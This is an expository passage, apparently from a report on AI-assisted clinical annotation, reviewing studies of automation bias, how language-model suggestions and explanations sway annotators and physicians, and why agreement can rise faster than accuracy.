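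The experts probably did not move too far toward the model's estimates. The model's estimate was closer to the reference than the expert's own in 297 cases and further away in 234, so giving it about half the weight was reasonable on average. The experts also seem to have distinguished good advice from bad. In the regression, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was better than theirs and 0.30 when it was worse. Rosbach and colleagues stress that 0.30 is well above zero and conclude that the experts could not fully disregard inaccurate suggestions. But nobody had told the experts which suggestions were inaccurate, so they could not use the advice without giving some weight to bad suggestions.

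The gap between 0.74 and 0.30 may also overstate how well the experts told good advice from bad. In many of the cases where the model did better, the expert's first estimate was unusually poor. A second estimate would tend to be closer to the reference, and therefore often closer to the model's answer, even without advice. No group made a second estimate without advice, so the effect of the advice cannot be separated from this ordinary variation.

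To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the reference. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched from their original side of the threshold to the model's. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. They report those 38 cases, 7% of the 560, as the automation bias rate, which is in line with the 6% to 11% they quote from Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of other medical fields.

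The overturning rate as defined above must be higher, because an expert could make this error only when their first estimate was on the right side of the threshold and the model's was on the wrong side. If the model was on the wrong side for at most half of the images, there were at most 280 such cases, so the rate was at least 14%. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the model, because an expert who assesses a sample near 25% twice will sometimes give estimates on different sides of the threshold.

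The average estimate improved, but more of the 67 changes did harm than good. An average over all estimates gives no special weight to the threshold, which matters to a laboratory deciding whether to sequence a sample. Total recall in Levy and colleagues' experiment similarly hid a loss.

Reading a clinical note differs from judging an image. The screen also showed the cells the model had detected and example images to explain its estimate, so the weight of 0.44 reflects those as well as the estimate itself.

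### Labelling text with a language model's suggestions

An early experiment with a language model found a comparable shift in text annotation. For *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts label transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India, choosing from 20 topics for each paragraph. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another that GPT-4 had already labelled. Every transcript therefore had one set of expert labels made with GPT-4's labels and one made without them, by different people.

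The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 rose from a kappa of 0.44 when they worked alone to 0.72 when they could see its suggestions, about halfway from their unassisted agreement to perfect agreement. The size of the shift varied widely. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.84 on one transcript but only from 0.60 to 0.69 on another. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96.

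GPT-4 consequently scored much higher when Choi and colleagues evaluated it against the assisted labels than against the unassisted ones. Its precision was 71.4% rather than 44.0%, and its recall was 79.5% rather than 57.7%.

Choi and colleagues concluded that the suggestions had anchored the experts. The suggestions clearly influenced them, but the experiment can't show how much of this influence was harmful, because nobody established which labels were right. With 20 overlapping topics, an expert may overlook a topic that fits and recognise it once the model suggests it. The result was highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test counted each of the roughly 176 paragraphs per condition as a separate observation, even though only four people labelled them.

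An earlier stage of the study gives a better idea of what the experts might have lost. Two of them drew up a list of topics with the help of GPT-4's list, and the other two worked without it. The assisted pair mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and ended with 12, while the unassisted pair ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though little of the text was about it.

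*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) studied a task on which reasonable people can differ. Annotators read social media comments about the housing market and labelled how concerned the writer was, what affected affordability, and what the writer thought made things better or worse. They labelled one dataset unaided, then corrected a language model's labels on another. They agreed with each other much more when correcting the model's labels, and the labels they used and how they combined them changed significantly.

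The model's labels did not shift similarly between the two sets of comments, so a difference between the sets probably does not explain the change. Practice may have contributed to the higher agreement, since the assisted round came second. Francis and colleagues describe the result as an erosion of human subjectivity. Calling the movement automation bias would make little sense for a question with no single right answer, but the dataset still loses information about how differently people read the same comment. Some clinical questions are like this too. For example, Nagoor and colleagues' clinicians seldom agreed on whether the writer of an intensive-care note believed the patient was improving.

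### Wrong advice in diagnosis and treatment

Experiments with physicians can show harm more directly because researchers know which advice is wrong. But these experiments concern diagnosis and treatment, not annotation, so their figures do not predict how often an annotator will keep a bad label.

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating a model's output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies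 typical of myasthenia gravis, but the flawed recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited a test result that was not in the case.

Physicians who had access to flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the comparison group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, this second gap was about twice as large in the flawed cases, or 29 points. The comparison group had good advice in every case, so part of the gap may come from the help it received rather than from flawed advice overturning correct judgements.

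Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from experience that a model was wrong. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 participants who reported being doctors treated 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The labels were meaningless. After each decision, the participants learned whether the patient had recovered.

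In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, yet participants gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. In the second, the drug did nothing, and participants gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They later rated the useless drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

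Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the labels may have been partly reasonable, since the disease was invented and participants had no knowledge of their own to judge them by. This is a better reason for deferring on the first few patients than in the final judgements, which participants made after seeing 60 outcomes each. But the AI was not the only cause of the mistake. Participants also credited the useless drug with a fair amount of success in patients for whom the AI had predicted little benefit, probably because 70% of patients recovered whatever the participants did.

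### Conditions that strengthen the pull

Few of these experiments properly test whether annotators move furthest toward the model's answer when the evidence is ambiguous, as one might expect. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants classified simulated tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on all ten that had one particular near-even mix.

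*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports a similar experiment. On the samples for which the AI gave wrong advice, participants misclassified 4% without the AI and between 32% and 35% with it. Because different people worked with and without the AI, the overturning rate has to be estimated by comparing the groups. Using the higher figure, it is (0.35 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or about 32%. Nearly everyone could classify these samples correctly without the AI, so wrong advice can evidently mislead people even when they are able to read the evidence themselves. It remains an open question whether wrong advice has a stronger effect when the evidence is unclear, since the AI never gave wrong advice on the easiest samples.

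*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest annotation experiment in this report. In it, 2,784 crowdworkers each checked ten values that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had in fact written the values and planted errors of known types. The crowdworkers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the annotation rules to spot.

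The 7/10 in the chest-pain note is an error of this last type, because it appears in the text and looks like a severity score. Only an annotator who applies the rule about the chief complaint will reject it.

The missed errors cannot all be attributed to the AI's influence. Beck and colleagues had no condition without suggestions, so some crowdworkers may have misunderstood the rules. One table supports this explanation. Its suggested value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. Only 21% of the crowdworkers accepted the value, and the rest trusted their own mistaken reading over the AI.

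The evidence on workload comes mainly from the countdown in the pathology experiment. Under time pressure, the experts' average reliance on the model rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), and the model's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 overturned judgements in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure (27.8 points from the reference, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be chance.

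A timer on each image also creates a different kind of time pressure than a long queue of notes. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which people relied on automation less when time was short. In Beck and colleagues' regression, crowdworkers who took longer missed fewer errors, but they chose their own pace and may have differed from faster workers in other ways.

Experienced annotators still move toward the model's answer, but less than inexperienced ones do. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the model fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two people were in the lowest band. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the differences were much larger. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions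 that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so an annotator's usual accuracy is a poor predictor of how well they will resist a wrong suggestion. Levy and colleagues' results also suggest this. The run of correct suggestions at the start may have made the effect larger, although in Beck and colleagues' experiment, whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven.

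Pathology experts who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the model, by 0.03 for each step on a five-point confidence scale (p = 0.050). Those who were more confident when working with the model relied on it more, by 0.08 per step. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the model increases reliance. But the experts rated their confidence as they submitted each estimate, so agreeing with the model may have made them more confident instead. In either case, an annotator's confidence in an assisted label is not good evidence that they reached it independently.

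Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their crowdworkers on their attitudes to AI a week before the experiment. The more sceptical ones caught more of the planted errors and, although they also rejected more correct values, were more accurate overall. Vinas and colleagues found no significant effect of attitudes to AI on how physicians treated their patients, but their sample was much smaller and they could easily have missed a modest effect. Scepticism was also more useful to the crowdworkers, who could check a value in the table at once, whereas the physicians had to work out a pattern from dozens of recoveries.

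The effort of making a correction has a clearer effect, because Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half of the crowdworkers to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. The other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type corrections marked fewer values as wrong, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer of its correct values. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, but the regression showed no difference.

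The extra work therefore did not make the labels worse on average, but it left more of the AI's errors in them. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the crowdworkers did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that people who mark a value wrong don't create extra work for themselves.

Most annotation software has a similar imbalance. In the chest-pain note, accepting the 7/10 takes no action, and deleting it might take one click. Moving the onset to "around 6 this morning" requires selecting a new span, and adding "Worse on the stairs" requires finding the words, selecting them and choosing a label.

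## What the model's evidence and written reasoning add

Checking a suggestion takes effort, and annotators who skip it can let errors through. A model could speed up checking by showing the words it relied on or giving a reason for the label, but this could also make a wrong label more convincing. The effect depends partly on how the model produces its evidence and reasons, and on whether the annotator can check them against the note.

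### How a model produces a label and a reason

The OPQRST study is a useful example because its prompts are public. Earlier systems for this task classified the words in a note one by one. Luo and colleagues instead asked a language model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Their prompt had six parts:

1. A description of the task, which told the model to find the chief complaint first.
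2. Definitions of the chief complaint and of the label to extract, such as onset.
3. Phrases a physician would look for, such as "presents with" before a complaint, or "yesterday" for an onset.
4. Reasoning steps for the model to fill in, including a self-verification step in which it went back over its reasoning before answering.
5. Three worked examples: a note with both the complaint and the label, a note with only the complaint, and a note with neither.
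6. An instruction to put an at-sign on either side of the final answer, so that software could find it.

For onset, the model had to find the verb phrase that introduces the complaint, name the complaint, find the time phrase that marks its start, and give the final answer. On the chest-pain note, a correct response would identify "presents with", then "chest pain", then "around 6 this morning". An annotator who saw this response would be reading a filled-in template, which the researchers had written with the model's help to imitate a physician's thinking. Its orderly steps are therefore weak evidence of how the model works.

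Steps written before the answer can still affect it, because a language model generates text piece by piece and each piece depends on the text before it. An explanation written after the answer cannot change it.

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the onset prompt to test their effect. The full prompt had an F1 of 0.94. Their table gives 0.84 without the reasoning steps and 0.769 without self-verification, but their text reports a gain of 7% from the reasoning steps and a rise from 0.86 to 0.94 from self-verification. The two versions nearly agree if the table's last two labels are swapped, since 0.769 to 0.84 is a gain of 7 points. Either way, both additions seem to have helped. But the prompt without reasoning steps also lacked the physician's cue phrases for the chief complaint, so the reasoning steps may not account for all of the improvement.

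The test was small. One physician labelled all 85 samples, which contained 63 onsets and 16 severity scores, so a 10-point difference in recall for onset amounts to about six spans. The model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is far behind current models. The comparison covered only onset and severity. With the full prompt, F1 was lower for region (0.736) and quality (0.673).

Luo and colleagues added self-verification because the model often reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong final answer. They also proposed showing annotators the reasoning, but did not test this. An annotator who agreed with sound reasoning could accept an answer that did not follow from it.

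A person's explanations also helped improve the model's instructions. Because the model answered in free text, an answer could be right without matching the physician's wording, so Luo and colleagues had the model judge whether the two meant the same thing. To develop the evaluation prompt, a person defined the task and asked the model whether it understood, then gave it a difficult case. When the model got the case wrong, the person corrected the answer and explained the correction. The model then rewrote the task definition to avoid similar mistakes, and the new definition was added to the prompt. The model's judgements then agreed well with a human evaluator's, with kappas from 0.745 for quality to 0.946 for severity.

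### What an annotator can check

A quotation from the note is easy to verify. *EviDx* (2026), a project on diagnosis with language models, required every piece of evidence to match text in the original case exactly. A check like this would catch an invented finding, such as the test result in the flawed diagnosis Bihorac describes.

An exact match shows only that the words are in the note. The 7/10 in the chest-pain note would pass this check, even though it rates the wrong pain. Someone still has to judge whether the words support the label. Physicians who reviewed 515 spans from 100 *EviDx* cases considered them both relevant and useful for the diagnosis in 91.8% of their judgements. The results were weaker for *MKE-Coder* (2025), a system that suggests diagnosis codes for Chinese medical records and retrieves sentences to support them. Professional coders judged that almost half of its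 sets of evidence fully supported the code, nearly half supported only part of it, and 3.84% did not support it at all.

Highlights can also come from the model's internal calculations. The coding interface in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* colours words according to attention weights, which are numbers the model assigns to parts of the text when it scores a code. A coder cannot tell from reading the note whether the coloured words determined the score.

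A model's written reasoning can mix several kinds of claim. Suppose the reason given for an onset label is "The present episode began when the pain returned." This states a fact about the patient, which the annotator can check against the note. It also assumes that onset means the start of the present episode, which the annotator can check only against the project's guidelines. The annotator may also read the sentence as an account of how the model reached its answer, but neither the note nor the guidelines can confirm that.

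Reviewers can approve of a rationale that played no part in the model's answer. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* calls a language model's reasons for its patient classifications "accurate and cogent", but this does not show that the model used those reasons to classify the patients.

### Whether the reasoning reflects how the model decided

An explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what actually led the model to its answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one of those concepts from the question and asked again. If the answer stayed the same, they counted the concept as cited but unused. Deleting a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and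 19.2% when the concept was a symptom.

This test probably exaggerates the problem. If a patient has chest pain that spreads to the left arm, worsens on the stairs and eases with rest, a model could use all three clues and still give the same answer after losing one. Spare clues may also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. The models were also less consistent on the questions where deletions had more effect, so some answers might have changed on a second attempt without any deletion. In one worked example, a concept that passed the test was DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own diagnosis and not among the facts of the case, so it is unclear what the deletion removed.

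Another result from Bolla and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. When they asked the same question ten times, the models usually repeated their answer (73% to 96% consistency), but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% between attempts. Some of this variation must be different wording for the same idea. Even so, an annotator may be seeing only one of several explanations the model could have given for the same label. The models were mostly small or old by current standards, and choosing an exam answer is different from marking a span, so the percentages may not apply to annotation.

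An annotator needs to know whether the label is right more than whether the model's reason is faithful, and can often check this in the note, however the model reached the label. A faithful reason can accompany a wrong label. For example, "A score out of ten gives the severity of pain" may describe exactly how the model arrived at 7/10. The reason is then useful because it exposes a rule that ignores which pain the score belongs to. An unfaithful reason does more damage when annotators treat it as a sign of the model's general competence. After seeing sensible reasons for twenty correct labels, they may expect the model to handle the next note sensibly too, although it may have been relying on a shortcut that fails there.

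A second model cannot yet dependably check the reasoning. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two physicians labelled 305 segments of a small model's reasoning about 40 real patients. Other language models judging the same segments caught only between 4% and 41% of those the physicians considered problematic. Kohli and colleagues used a strict standard, counting hedged and partly true statements as problematic. But partly true statements are a large part of the risk in annotation, because they are the ones an annotator is most likely to accept.

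### Do reasons expose errors or persuade?

Researchers have two main hypotheses about how seeing a model's reasons affects people. The first is that reasons make suggestions easier to check. An annotator who would not search a long note for the basis of a label might read one quoted sentence, and a bad argument might reveal that a label is wrong. People should then accept more of the correct suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones. The second is that a fluent explanation makes any answer seem better founded, so people should accept more of both the correct and the wrong suggestions.

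Overall accuracy cannot separate these hypotheses, because if a model is usually right, persuasion alone will raise accuracy. To separate them, an experiment has to hold the model's answers fixed, vary the explanation, and report results separately for the model's correct and wrong answers.

#### Image explanations for clinicians

The best-known clinical experiment of this kind is by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023). *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. All of them saw the model's predictions, and a randomly assigned half also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

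Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood the heatmaps had a reason to reject the prediction.

Clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without the model. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, an improvement that was not statistically significant.

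The heatmaps therefore did not help clinicians spot the model's errors, but there is no sign that they made clinicians more likely to accept those errors. The heatmaps may have been hard to interpret. A highlighted bone shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not how, so a clinician has to work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age. Highlighted words in a note are easier to interpret, so quoted evidence could still help.

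#### Written explanations and sources

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 320 online participants. The participants read a profile of a student or a worker and predicted whether the student had passed a course or the worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

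The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed predictions significantly more often when a neutral explanation was included, and the extremely persuasive style worked less well. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. This breakdown was exploratory, but it fits the persuasion hypothesis. Participants also could not check the reasons, because a profile does not show whether the student passed.

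*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied explanations and sources separately. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions that had two possible answers. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious language model that was right half the time. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong | Difference |
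|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The differences start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as persuasion would. The rise was larger for right answers, but not significantly. Only the sources reduced agreement with wrong answers, and adding an explanation to them cancelled most of that benefit.

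Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have helped participants spot the errors. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, followed by figures of 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

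Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. The source is easier for an annotator to check, because it is the note already on the screen.

#### A task on which written reasons helped

The strongest evidence that explanations make suggestions easier to check comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with suggested answers of which 60% were correct. Participants who saw only the suggestion scored 48.5%, and those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%.

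Explanations helped participants respond better to both correct and wrong suggestions. Participants accepted 89.2% of the correct suggestions with an explanation and 62.5% without one. When the suggestion was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without. Persuasion can't explain this second result, since it would lead people to accept wrong suggestions. But each group had only 20 people, and those who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

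Explanations did not have the same benefit in Cohen and colleagues' experiments with visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment, people who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

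The contrast suggests that written reasons help most when readers can check each step against text in front of them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and an explanation directs the reader to the relevant words. It is harder to check a verbal account of a visual pattern or a reason for predicting that a student will pass. Clinical annotation resembles the LSAT in that the evidence is on the page, but an intensive-care note or a set of 200 reports takes far more searching than a short argument.

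The effort of checking a model's explanations may cancel out their benefit. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people using a language model to label data, found that participants who saw the model's explanations agreed more with its labels. The paper argues that people ignore explanations when verifying them takes more effort than it seems worth, and that this is often the case when labelling text.

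#### Physicians and citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and citations from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each citation supported the model's answer before giving their own final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

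| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 (35%) of the 48 cases in which the model was wrong. In 15 of those 17 cases, they had judged that a citation supported the model.

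The physicians had reason to give supporting citations some weight, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. The damage came from citations that seemed to support a wrong answer. The physicians had read and rated these citations, so looking at the evidence was not enough to protect them.

Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the model's answer without citations, so the experiment cannot show that citations caused these changes. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, since a physician who has already accepted an answer may be more likely to see support for it. Physicians were told to judge support separately from correctness, but people may not be able to do so reliably.

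Medical training may offer some protection against bad explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. The paper also cites evidence that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give a model's advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

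### The missing experiment in clinical annotation

No published clinical annotation study appears to have shown people the same suggested labels with and without a rationale. The closest is an experiment with *MKE-Coder*. Two novice and two intermediate coders each coded 100 medical records under three conditions: with codes and evidence from MKE-Coder, with codes from another model, MSMN, and without assistance. They took three-week breaks between conditions.

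With MKE-Coder, the novices were 6.66% more accurate and 26.02% faster than with MSMN, and the intermediate coders were 3.30% more accurate and 33.00% faster. MKE-Coder also suggested better codes, with an accuracy of 74.32% in a separate test compared with 68.50% for MSMN, so these gains do not show that evidence helps. The difference between the models could explain the coders' whole improvement in accuracy. The increase in speed is harder to attribute to better codes alone, but four coders are too few to determine the cause.

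Other studies vary even more things at once. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each reviewed ten patients' records by hand and another ten by correcting a model's values, which came with links to their sources. This comparison measures the effect of the whole system, as does Gallifant and colleagues' trial of highlighted evidence for immune-related adverse events, so neither study can show what the annotators would have done with the values alone.

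The effect of rationales on clinical annotation therefore has to be inferred from other tasks. The case for showing quoted evidence is stronger, because an annotator can easily compare it with the note. The case for showing written reasoning depends mainly on the LSAT result and on the assumption that annotators will check the reasons they read.

### A fluent reason for the wrong onset

The chest-pain note shows how the two can differ. A project could define onset as the start of the current episode, but suppose it follows Luo and colleagues, who define it as the beginning of the chief complaint. In one of their worked examples, chest pain started "about 7 or 7:30 this evening" and was then off and on, and the correct answer is the earlier time. By this rule, the onset in the chest-pain note is "around 6 this morning".

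The model suggests "about an hour before arrival" and gives this reason:

> The earlier pain resolved completely. The present episode began when the pain returned about an hour before arrival, and this is the onset that matters for emergency assessment.

The reason reads well, and its facts are close to those in the note. It mentions the earlier pain, which makes it look as if the model considered the alternative. The mistake is in the last clause, which replaces the project's definition with one that a physician might find sensible, and everything else follows from that replacement. An annotator who checks the times will find them in the note and may think the check has succeeded. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method of auditing reasoning, which can approve steps that follow coherently from a false premise.

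Now remove the reason and show only evidence. If the software highlights just "about an hour before arrival", the annotator learns that the phrase is in the note and refers to the pain, but can easily miss what comes before it. If the software shows the whole sentence, the annotator reads this:

> Started around 6 this morning, went away, then came back about an hour before arrival and has not let up since.

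The annotator now sees the words "started" and "came back" side by side, with no indication of which time to prefer, so they have to apply the definition themselves. They could still choose the wrong time, but they would not have read a model-generated argument for it.

A longer quotation would also help with severity, because it would show "chronic low back pain" next to the 7/10. So the useful quotation is often longer than the span the project wants to record. A written reason could also help if it stated the assumption behind the label, for example "This label treats onset as the start of the current episode". The annotator could check that sentence against the guidelines in a few seconds.

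### Why highlights cannot reveal what the model overlooked

Highlights show only the text a model selected, so text it rejected looks the same as text it missed. In the chest-pain note, neither "Worse on the stairs, better sitting down" nor "Denies nausea" is highlighted. Only the first should have been highlighted, but the annotator has to read both to find that out.

Even perfect checking of the highlights would not recover the spans the model missed. Suppose the annotator examines all seven suggestions, corrects the onset and deletes the 7/10. The six remaining labels are all correct, so precision rises from 0.71 to 1. But recall rises only from 0.63 to 0.75, because two of the eight reference spans are still missing. F1 is then 12/14, or 0.86, which is the highest score the annotator can reach by working only on the highlighted text.

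Evidence can make this problem worse if it persuades people to stop reading. The coders who assessed MKE-Coder classed evidence as fully supportive when it allowed someone to trust the code and skip the rest of the record. Skipping the rest saves time, and it is safe if the only question is whether the record contains support for that code, but the coder could miss a passage that contradicts the code or calls for an additional one. MKE-Coder searches for sentences that match the keywords of a candidate code, so it may not retrieve a contradictory passage that uses different words.

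Human highlights are often incomplete as well. In *MDACE* (2023), a collection of hospital records, professional coders marked the evidence for each billing code. The paper notes that coders learn to find sufficient evidence, not all of it. Coders often found passages that a colleague had missed, and both later agreed to include them. Some marked only "effusions" when the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". A model trained on such highlights could also learn to stop at the first adequate passage.

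Reviewers can find omissions if they look at the whole case. In 13 of the 100 cases in the *EviDx* review, most of the physicians who assessed the case agreed that minor evidence was missing. The majority found no major omissions, and the physicians reached no majority in four other cases.

A model can at least draw attention to labels it left empty. Luo and colleagues' worked examples write "not provided" for a step with no matching text. If the software displayed "Provocation: not provided", the annotator would have a specific claim to check and might find the mention of stairs. This would not help the annotator notice "better sitting down", because palliation already has an entry.

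## Why agreement between annotators can rise more than accuracy

When annotators see the same suggestions, they can agree more without their labels becoming more accurate. In the randomised trial by Gallifant and colleagues, the most detailed clinical experiment on this point, agreement rose steeply but accuracy rose only a little.

### The trial

The trial's system searches a clinical note for six reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors: inflammation of the lungs, liver, bowel, heart, skin and thyroid. For each reaction, it fills in three labels. The severity grade runs from 0 (absent) to 5, the attribution records whether the clinician blamed the immune drug, and the certainty records how sure the clinician was. Current and past episodes are labeled separately, which makes 36 labels per note.

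A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produces the labels in stages, with separate prompts for detecting a reaction, grading it, and assessing attribution and certainty. The system runs the detection and grading stages three times and uses another prompt to settle any differences between runs. Each label comes with a brief rationale and a snippet copied exactly from the note.

On 263 notes that experts had labelled, the system detected current reactions with an F1 of 0.92 but graded them with an F1 of 0.66, mostly because it confused the middle grades. On 884 notes written later, its F1 for labelling current reactions as present or absent was 0.72. The trial used notes from the older collection, so the system's suggestions were probably better than those an annotator would see on new notes.

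The 17 research staff had an hour of training and then annotated 20 notes each. For ten notes, they used a web application with the model's labels already filled in and its evidence highlighted. For the other ten, they worked without the model and typed their labels into a spreadsheet. Gallifant and colleagues randomised which method came first and which set of ten notes went with it.

The median time per note fell by 43.5%, from 428 seconds to 242. The main accuracy measure counted a note as correct only if all six current grades matched the reference. By this measure, accuracy rose from 19.4% (33 of 170 notes) to 25.9% (44 of 170). The odds ratio was 1.45, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.08 (P = 0.045). This is weak evidence of an improvement, especially as the analysis did not correct for testing several outcomes.

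The table shows the accuracy of individual labels for current reactions, and Krippendorff's alpha for each set of notes.

| Label | Accuracy without the model | Accuracy with the model | P value for accuracy | Alpha, set A | Alpha, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 76.3% | 80.9% | 0.607 | 0.22 to 0.85 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| Attribution | 84.1% | 93.3% | 0.00006 | 0.22 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
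| Certainty | 76.4% | 85.4% | 0.001 | 0.18 to 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.74 |

The results are similar when past reactions are included. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.3% for grade (P = 0.791), from 86.4% to 92.8% for attribution (P = 0.00003) and from 79.8% to 85.5% for certainty (P = 0.021). These P values come from a test that counts how many participants improved, regardless of how much. For attribution, the P value is so low that all 16 participants in the analysis must have improved. For grade, only 8 of the 14 whose accuracy changed did better with the model.

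Annotators' accuracy clearly improved for attribution, which the model handled well, but it is uncertain whether it improved for grade, which the model handled poorly. Agreement rose by about the same amount for both. The suggestions seem to have made annotators' grades more alike almost regardless of whether they made them closer to the reference.

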